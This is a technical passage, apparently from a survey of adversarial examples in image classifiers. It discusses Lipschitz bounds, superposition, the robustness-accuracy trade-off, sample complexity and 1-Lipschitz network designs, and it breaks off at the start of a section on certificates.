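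A network can therefore be highly sensitive relative to its margin without being accurate, which weakens the first of the four tests of the comparison with gain. Vulnerability in an accurate network does not show that accuracy caused it. Training could in principle remove the vulnerability of a random network, whose score is small because its weights are unrelated to its inputs. If training aligned $w$ with the image in the example, the boundary would be 27.7 away instead of 0.5. Standard training does not seem to do this. The ResNet-56 described earlier lost its whole margin within 0.07 on one CIFAR-10 image, a seventh of the typical distance for a random linear score. One image is weak evidence, but it suggests that training adds to the sensitivity a network has at initialization.

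Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks. They scaled MNIST images to have norm 28, trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and attacked 1,000 images. For most of these images, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, roughly as the theory for random weights would predict.

### Is a trained network nearly linear?

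*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on trained ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within each region where the same neurons are active. The line between an image and its adversarial example crossed many regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction did, whereas under a strict reading of the explanation both images should lie in the same region. The paper concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

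The strict reading is false, but the number of regions a line crosses is a poor guide to how much the slope changes. Crossing from one region to the next may switch only one neuron among thousands on or off, with almost no effect on the gradient. In a random two-layer network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, dozens of neurons switch state before the line reaches the boundary, yet the network stays close to linear over that distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the gradient alone closely predicted how much attacks damaged their trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are as close to linear as random ones.

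### The Lipschitz constant of a random network

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, worked out how steep a random network can be anywhere in its input space. They scale the weights so that each hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average, which makes the output typically about as large as $\|x\|_2$. For a network with $h$ hidden layers and no biases, they proved that with high probability the Lipschitz constant is within a fixed factor of

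$$\sqrt{d\,(1+\ln h)}\ \text{ for ℓ2 changes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\,\sqrt{1+\ln h}\ \text{ for ℓ∞ changes}.$$

Going from one hidden layer to ten raises the value of both formulas by a factor of only 1.8. But the product of the layers' spectral norms would rise more than 11,000-fold, because each additional square weight matrix has a norm of about 2.8.

Dividing the typical output by the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant gives a radius of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d(1+\ln h)}$ within which no attack can succeed. The theorems on random networks place adversarial examples at a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$. The two distances agree apart from constants and factors that depend on depth. In these networks, then, the slope at a typical input is nearly as steep as it is anywhere, so the large Lipschitz constant is not due to a few unusual inputs.

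Real networks don't meet the conditions for this result either. Each layer's width must be at least a constant times $d\,h^6(1+\ln h)$. If the constant is 1, that is about ten billion neurons per layer for a network with ten hidden layers and CIFAR-10 images as input. The bounds are also further apart when the network has biases. For common bias distributions, Dirksen and colleagues' upper bound grows with the square root of the depth and slightly with the width.

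### Attacks that work on one network only

Training can also make a network sensitive in ways that don't come from useful features. Nakkiran showed this by attacking one network while requiring a group of others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, to keep their original answers. A new network trained on the attacked images learned nothing about the true labels. Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and compared it with ordinary attacks. With random targets, networks trained on ordinary attacked images reached 62.0% accuracy on the real test set, while those trained on Nakkiran's kind reached 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With deterministic targets, the figures were 33.4% and 7.8%.

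One paper calls an adversarial example a bug if it works without adding or removing a feature that predicts the label. Bugs are easy to make deliberately. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, attacks built to affect only one network made it predict the chosen wrong class 98.1% of the time. But after a random flip, crop, slight rotation or change of colour, 85.7% of these images went back to their original label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary attacked images kept the wrong one.

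To find out how often ordinary attacks produce bugs, Crawford and colleagues needed a measure that works on a single image:

1. They trained four more networks with the same recipe as the attacked one, but with different random starting weights, and averaged their predicted probabilities.
2. They measured how far the attack moved this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between the probabilities before and after.
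3. They divided the result by the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class.

A value of 1 means the attack changed the other networks' answer as much as swapping, say, a dog for a frog would. A value near 0 means the attack changed only the attacked network's answer. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks with a value below 0.10 count as bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

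| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
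| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On the standard network, most of the smallest successful attacks were bugs, but almost none of the attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 were. With a larger budget, a gradient attack apparently finds the features that networks share, even though useless directions would also work.

The proportions depend heavily on the cutoff. At a budget of 1/255, the share of bugs is 64.3% with a cutoff of 0.10 but only 23.1% with a cutoff of 0.01, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum. Some of the apparent bugs could also be images close to the attacked network's boundary, where a slight push along a shared feature changes that network's classification but not the others'. Conversely, networks trained by the same recipe could share a sensitivity to an uninformative pattern, which the measure would count as a feature.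 The near-zero share of bugs at 8/255 is good evidence that ordinary attacks transfer within a family of networks, and somewhat weaker evidence that they use informative patterns.

Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but left the features unchanged. An attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.38 to manipulate features after either standard or sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Zhang, He and colleagues had reported in 2024 that sharpness-aware training gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. If it does this by removing bugs, networks can lose this part of their sensitivity without losing accuracy, as one would expect if that sensitivity never helped them.

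### When features overlap inside the network

A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. It can still represent 100 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many of them together.

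A small example shows how this leads to an error. Suppose there are four classes with one input each, and the correct class is the one with the largest input. A network with two hidden dimensions could assign the classes the directions up, right, down and left. Classes 1 and 3 then have opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, so the scores for classes 1 and 2 are $x_1-x_3$ and $x_2-x_4$.

For the input $(0.6,\,0.5,\,0.1,\,0.1)$, these scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the network correctly outputs class 1. If an attacker lowers $x_1$ and $x_4$ by 0.03 and raises $x_2$ and $x_3$ by 0.03, the scores become 0.44 and 0.46. The network then outputs class 2, although $x_1$ is still the largest input. Half of the shift came from $x_3$ and $x_4$, which are irrelevant to the choice between the first two classes. With four hidden dimensions, each score could equal its own input. The attacker would then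 have to make $x_2$ larger than $x_1$, which would change the true answer too.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a larger version of this task, with sparse inputs and networks that were over 95% accurate. They derived the best ℓ2 attack from the weights. It changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the two competing classes' directions. Gradient descent found almost the same attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial example at any limit on perturbation size they tested.

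In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used a model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. If 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to $100/20-1=4$. A change of ℓ2 length 0.1, spread over the other 99 inputs, can shift that feature by $0.1\times\sqrt{4}=0.2$ before the output layer, although each input changes by only about 0.01. The model learns negative biases that suppress weak interference, but a large enough combined shift overcomes them.

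Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so the model benefits from packing in more of them. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the model arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing the data also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge but expect to work against their result. In a second test, they held the data fixed and used adversarial training, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the standard model had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

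### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody can yet directly increase or decrease superposition in an ordinary image classifier, so the most important experiment, changing superposition and measuring the effect on robustness, has not been done. Gorton and Lewis could only run the reverse experiment. They looked for signs of less superposition in the more robust of several ResNet-18 networks, which other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

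Their indicator was the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. More superposition should make this harder. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis say they know of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But a robust network may instead discard information. Its activations would then vary in fewer directions and be easier to rebuild, whether or not features overlapped.

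The researchers also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, images from a single-step attack 128, and images from a stronger multi-step attack 351. In earlier stages, the stronger attack raised the number by 12% to 39%. The first version of their chart exaggerated these differences, and they corrected it in September 2025. An attack that works through interference should activate many features, but so might any attack that produces unusual activations.

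Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, which forced the directions representing different classes to overlap. An attack meant to make the network classify a truck as a car also changed the scores for horse and ship, and they tested whether these overlaps predicted such side effects. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 0.16 when it had 10. In networks without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

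Part of this correlation follows from linear algebra. If an attack moves the last layer's activations from the truck direction towards the car direction, every other class score changes according to its overlap with that movement. In the experiment, attacks did move activations in roughly this way when dimensions were scarce, but the experiment didn't measure how much of the network's vulnerability the overlap causes. The narrowest layer also cut clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, although the overlaps followed the same trend in ResNet-50 networks that kept more of their accuracy.

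### Superposition and non-robust features

The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, so any network that relies on that pattern is vulnerable. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it.

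They also explain transfer differently, though here the explanations can be combined. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, because each network arranged its features differently. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Networks trained on the same data can therefore have the same weaknesses even if no individual input is a fragile feature.

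Superposition is consistent with the relabelled-dataset experiments. A network could not learn the true classes from interference alone, but the attack in the four-class example also raised $x_2$, which is real evidence for class 2, and lowered $x_1$. A new network could learn from those changes. Gorton and Lewis similarly argue that attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

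Stevinson and colleagues stress that vulnerability does not require superposition. For example, a random linear score has a single output and no features to overlap, and the classifier with a weight of 40 had only two inputs. A real network could both rely on faint patterns in the image and represent them with overlapping features.

Extra dimensions would help in only one of the two examples. In the four-class example, adding two dimensions removes the vulnerability without reducing accuracy. In the example with two measurements, adding neurons doesn't make the second measurement less fragile, and a classifier has to give it less weight to become robust. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a network that reduces overlap between features can represent fewer of them. That holds for a network of a given size, but a larger one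 might be able to represent the same features with less overlap.

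## Does lower sensitivity cost accuracy?

If accurate networks resemble high-gain controllers, making them less sensitive should lower their clean accuracy, and adversarial training usually does lower it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each network with the same budget used to train it.

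| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Standard network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Mixing clean images into the training didn't eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. At 8/255, training on half clean and half attacked images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%. The loss almost disappeared with small budgets. An ℓ2 budget of 0.08 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, and an MNIST network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 became slightly more accurate. Adversarial training also improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but this benefit shrank and eventually reversed as the training set grew.

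*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern in 18 standard ImageNet networks: smaller input changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On one of its fitted curves, the ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example falls from 0.033 at 70% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. The networks also differ in design, so the curve can't show that higher accuracy itself shortens the distance.

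### A distribution where accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and they prove that it is for one distribution. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p\ge0.5$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, one of these weak features alone gives the right class 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of $\pm0.03$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. The average corresponds to the faint measurement with a weight of 40 in the earlier two-feature example. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta=0.06$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature, giving each the mean of the opposite class.

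The theorem states that against this attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof compares attacked inputs with clean inputs of the other class.

1. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and $B$ its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. Its overall clean error is $pA+(1-p)B$, which is at most $\delta$.
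2. With probability $p$, an attacked input has the right first feature and weak features that point to the wrong class. It then looks exactly like a clean input of the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens at rate $B$.
3. With probability $1-p$, the first feature is wrong too, and the attacked input looks like an ordinary clean input of the other class. The classifier gets it right at rate $A$.
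4. Robust accuracy is therefore at most $(1-p)A+pB$. Since $p\ge0.5$, this is no more than $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

Suppose $p=0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the inputs with a misleading first feature, so its robust accuracy is at most $0.95\times0.2=19\%$. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. More data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

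Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same effect in linear classifiers that tell a handwritten 5 from a 7. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, as the comparison with gain predicts. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates on real images, though they tested it here only on simple images with a linear classifier.

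### Errors at the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of a classifier into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary because they lie within ε of it.

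Their example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because a perturbation of at most ε can move any input into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, with a natural error of 50%, but it has no boundary error. Robust error is the sum of the two, so it is 100% for the accurate classifier and 50% for the constant one.

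The decomposition led to a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{loss}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises sensitivity directly, by penalising any change in the output within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right. The designer chooses $\beta$, and in the striped example a very small value leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, while a very large one leads to the constant classifier. The temperature of the loss plays a similar role in networks built to have a fixed Lipschitz constant. An entry based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, ahead of about 2,000 other submissions.

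Both errors can be zero if the classes are far enough apart, so the formula alone does not imply a trade-off. In the striped example the classes touch, and in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution the attacker can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Whether robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs depends on whether an attacker can similarly make features of one class look like those of another.

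### Are the classes in image datasets separated?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. A classifier can correctly label every point within $\varepsilon$ of two images with different labels only if the images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

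| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0 |

These are distances between training images. With true labels, test images were slightly further from the training images of other classes, at least 0.220 for CIFAR-10. In SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the researchers left out a few images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels.

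They then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate, robust and locally Lipschitz. Suppose images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\,\text{class }i),$$

where the distance is to the nearest member of the class, and choose the class with the smallest value. Moving $x$ by some distance can't change its distance to a class by more than that, so each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. If an attacker moves the image by less than $r$, $f_y$ stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the answer doesn't change.

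For CIFAR-10, $r=0.106$. The gap between the two best classes is at least 2 and can shrink by at most $2/r\approx19$ per unit of distance, so the slope is at most 9.4 times the margin. If an attacker can fool a network by moving an image a distance of at most 0.031, the network's slope must be at least 32 times its margin. The images are therefore far enough apart that classifying them doesn't require nearly as much sensitivity as a standard network has.

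Neural networks can represent such a classifier too. Yang and colleagues trained a wide residual network on data that included the CIFAR-10 test images, and it classified 100% of those images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. Because the network was trained on the test images, this result doesn't show that it would be as accurate on new ones.

### Why separation does not settle the question

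The ℓ∞ distance counts only the largest difference, so two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if any colour value differs by 54 of its 255 steps. Almost any two photographs differ that much somewhere. Even when labels were assigned at random, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes was 0.125, twice what the budget requires. The construction would therefore give a perfectly accurate and robust classifier even for labels that nobody could predict on new images.

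A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would also pass the test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 inputs, every pair of inputs from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. A classifier could be accurate and robust on all 50,000 inputs and still face the trade-off on new ones. Yang and colleagues object that the theorem's Gaussian classes overlap, whereas real image classes are separated. The Gaussian classes do overlap, but a finite sample wouldn't reveal it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare because none appear in the test sets.

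Human vision is better evidence that the classes are separated, since people seem to classify photographs accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier can match a person, but the last few points of clean accuracy could depend on those features.

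### Learning a robust classifier from few examples

The training data may not be enough to find an accurate and robust classifier, even if one exists. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ in $d$ dimensions. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or $-1$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. A learner can use a single example of the positive class as a weight vector $w$, which equals $\theta$ plus an error three times as long as $\theta$.

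On a new input, the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel. The score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 950, so clean accuracy is practically 100%. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the errors add up. This lowers the score by about 12,600 and reduces robust accuracy to below 1%. If the learner averages ten examples, the errors in the weights shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, the attack lowers the score by only 5,700, and robust accuracy is practically 100%.

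Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, while robust accuracy requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, with any learning algorithm. The sensitivity in this example comes from errors in estimating the weights and has no benefit. The correct weights are both more accurate and more robust, so there is no conflict like the one in the thermostat example.

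CIFAR-10 networks seem to have the same difficulty. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it had learned the classes well, but its robustness did not fully carry over to new images.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, in the same Gaussian model, one labelled example suffices if there are enough unlabelled ones.

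The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, similar to MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate on clean inputs. But if it first rounds every entry to $+1$ or $-1$, changes smaller than 1 have no effect, and robustness requires no extra examples. Rounding has an infinite slope at zero, yet it makes the classifier more robust because no data lie there. On MNIST, adding a rounding layer gave nearly the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

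Robust classification can require more data than accurate classification even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows this for classes that a linear classifier can separate with perfect accuracy and robustness. For some of these distributions, clean error falls in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ examples, but robust error is at least proportional to $d/n$ for any algorithm, where $d$ is the input dimension. The extra factor of $d$ disappears if the classes are further apart than the perturbation budget requires. CIFAR-10 images are that far apart, but the theorem needs a linear boundary whose margin exceeds the budget, which is a much stronger condition than large distances between pairs of images.

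### Finding it may take too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle to robustness. If one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, testing them all on a number of training examples proportional to $\log N$ is enough to find one that is nearly as good. With $2^d$ candidates, about $d$ examples would be enough, but when $d$ is large there are too many candidates to test.

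They then constructed a task on which this search seems unavoidable. A simple linear classifier solves it accurately but not robustly. A very robust classifier also exists, and a polynomial number of examples is enough to identify it. Finding it requires locating a few hidden directions in which the two classes are far apart, even though both classes match ordinary Gaussian noise in their averages, variances and many higher moments. They proved that no efficient algorithm can do this if it learns only from averages over the data, as most common methods do, including stochastic gradient descent.

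*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result. In its task, the ideal classifier can withstand changes comparable in size to the inputs, but no efficient algorithm can learn it if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Both papers use artificial tasks, and neither shows that the robust features of photographs are hidden in this way. But they show that a robust classifier for photographs could exist even if no practical training method could find it.

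### Sensitivity and accuracy in trained networks

Yang and colleagues also measured how sensitive trained networks were. For each test image, a ten-step gradient search looked for the point within the budget that gave the largest ratio

$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_\infty},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores. They averaged this ratio over the test images and called it the empirical Lipschitz constant. Like any slope found by searching, it may be too low. The table gives their results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss at each training image, and locally linear regularisation penalises curvature around it as well.

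| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Empirical Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

Every method that lowered sensitivity also lowered clean accuracy, but not in proportion. Switching from standard training to TRADES with $\beta=1$ caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 then halved the Lipschitz constant and lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

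On Restricted ImageNet, locally linear regularisation cut the Lipschitz constant from about 32,200 to 4,800 and raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 52.6%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.4%. Accuracy under a stronger attack was still 50.2%. Most of the standard network's sensitivity was evidently unnecessary for accuracy. Lowering the constant further did reduce clean accuracy on this dataset, since TRADES with $\beta=6$ brought the constant down to 201 but reached only 88.9%.

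Comparing gradient regularisation with adversarial training shows why the Lipschitz constant alone is a poor guide to robustness. The constants are almost equal, at 28.5 for gradient regularisation and 26.2 for adversarial training, but adversarial training gives twice the accuracy under attack. Within a budget of 0.031, the scores can change by a total of about 0.9 with gradient regularisation and 0.8 with adversarial training. Such a change reverses a decision only if the margin is smaller than the change. The network with gradient regularisation therefore probably had smaller margins and was more sensitive relative to them.

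Yang and colleagues did not report margins, so this is an inference, and other explanations are possible. The constants are averages, so the network could be steep around a minority of images even when its constant is low. Gradient regularisation also flattens the loss at the training images, which could make the search for steep points stall, as it did for the PDF detector, so the constant for this network may be too low.

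As in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, robustness was much higher on the training images. The adversarially trained network classified 93% of them correctly under attack, 50 points more than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training so that the network memorises less, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, TRADES with $\beta=3$ and dropout classified 94.1% of clean images and 62.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 96.7% and 1.5% for standard training. Part of the accuracy lost in robust training therefore comes from poor generalisation, which better training or more data can reduce.

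### How large the cost is now

The largest improvements since then have come with much more data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of its CIFAR-10 table, in which the top two networks are from 2023. Both reached 93.3% clean accuracy, and their robust accuracies were 71.1% and 70.7%. *Auto-ART* (2026) confirms the 70.7% figure. A later scaling study of adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 73.7%.

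In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues' network lost 40 percentage points of accuracy under attack, falling from 87% to 47%. The leading network in 2023 lost 22 points. The 2018 figure comes from a weaker attack, so the real improvement is probably larger.

Both 2023 networks trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They were also large, with 70 layers. New training methods for smaller networks have achieved much less. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on an 18-layer network, where one from 2020 reaches 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy, and one from 2023 reaches 81.9% and 49.4%. For a medium-sized network, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a 2026 method with 86.4% clean accuracy and between 48% and 60% accuracy under various attacks. These comparisons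 don't separate the effects of data and size, but they fit Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust training lacks data.

Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) puts the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks at 82% to 94% for the usual ℓ∞ budget, while its standard reference network reaches 99.4%. It also compares each robust network with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture and finds a substantial loss of accuracy. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, however, it reports that some robust networks have clean accuracy comparable to the reference network's.

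The simultaneous rise in clean and robust accuracy is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which limits the two accuracies jointly. A network below that limit can improve both. The 2018 networks were evidently well below any such limit for CIFAR-10, so most of the accuracy they lost was not a necessary result of lower sensitivity. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

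## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training lowers a network's sensitivity only as a by-product. A more direct way to test the comparison with gain is to limit the Lipschitz constant before training, then measure the trained network's accuracy and robustness. Designers do this by using layers that each have a constant of at most 1. By the product bound, the whole network's constant is then also at most 1, which makes the network 1-Lipschitz.

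### Layers that do not stretch

The simplest method is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. A layer with singular values of 3 and 0.6 ends up with 1 and 0.2. It no longer stretches anything, but it shrinks differences along its second direction to a fifth of their size. After several such layers, the network may be much less sensitive than the limit allows.

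Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this. All their singular values are 1, so they only rotate or reflect their input and preserve every distance. An ordinary gradient step would destroy this property, and Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep it:

- A penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ pulls the weights back towards orthogonality, though they never quite reach it.
- A formula such as $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ turns any parameters $\theta$ into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, $\theta-\theta^\top$ contains a single free number $a$, and $W$ is a rotation by the angle $a$. Gradient descent can then change $\theta$ freely.
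- A modified optimiser rotates the current matrix slightly at each step instead of adding to it.

The activation function also affects the slope. ReLU never stretches a difference, but it blocks the gradient at every inactive neuron. If the gradient is spread evenly over all the neurons and half of them are inactive, its length shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each layer. After ten layers, a network that could have a slope of 1 has a slope of only 1/32, and its margins are correspondingly small.

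GroupSort, an activation function that Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, divides a layer's neurons into groups, often pairs, and sorts the values in each group in descending order. It turns $(-2,1)$ into $(1,-2)$, where ReLU would give $(0,1)$. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length when it passes back through the activation.

The function $|x|$ shows the difference between ReLU and sorting. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but each layer then has norm $\sqrt2$, and scaling both to norm 1 leaves only $|x|/2$. With sorting, the first layer can compute $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, which becomes $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$ after sorting. A second layer with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ then returns $|x|$, and both layers have norm 1. ReLU networks can overcome this limitation with residual connections. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof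 that such networks can be 1-Lipschitz and still approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

### From an input to its certificate

Consider a small network with two orthogonal layers and a sorting step between them:

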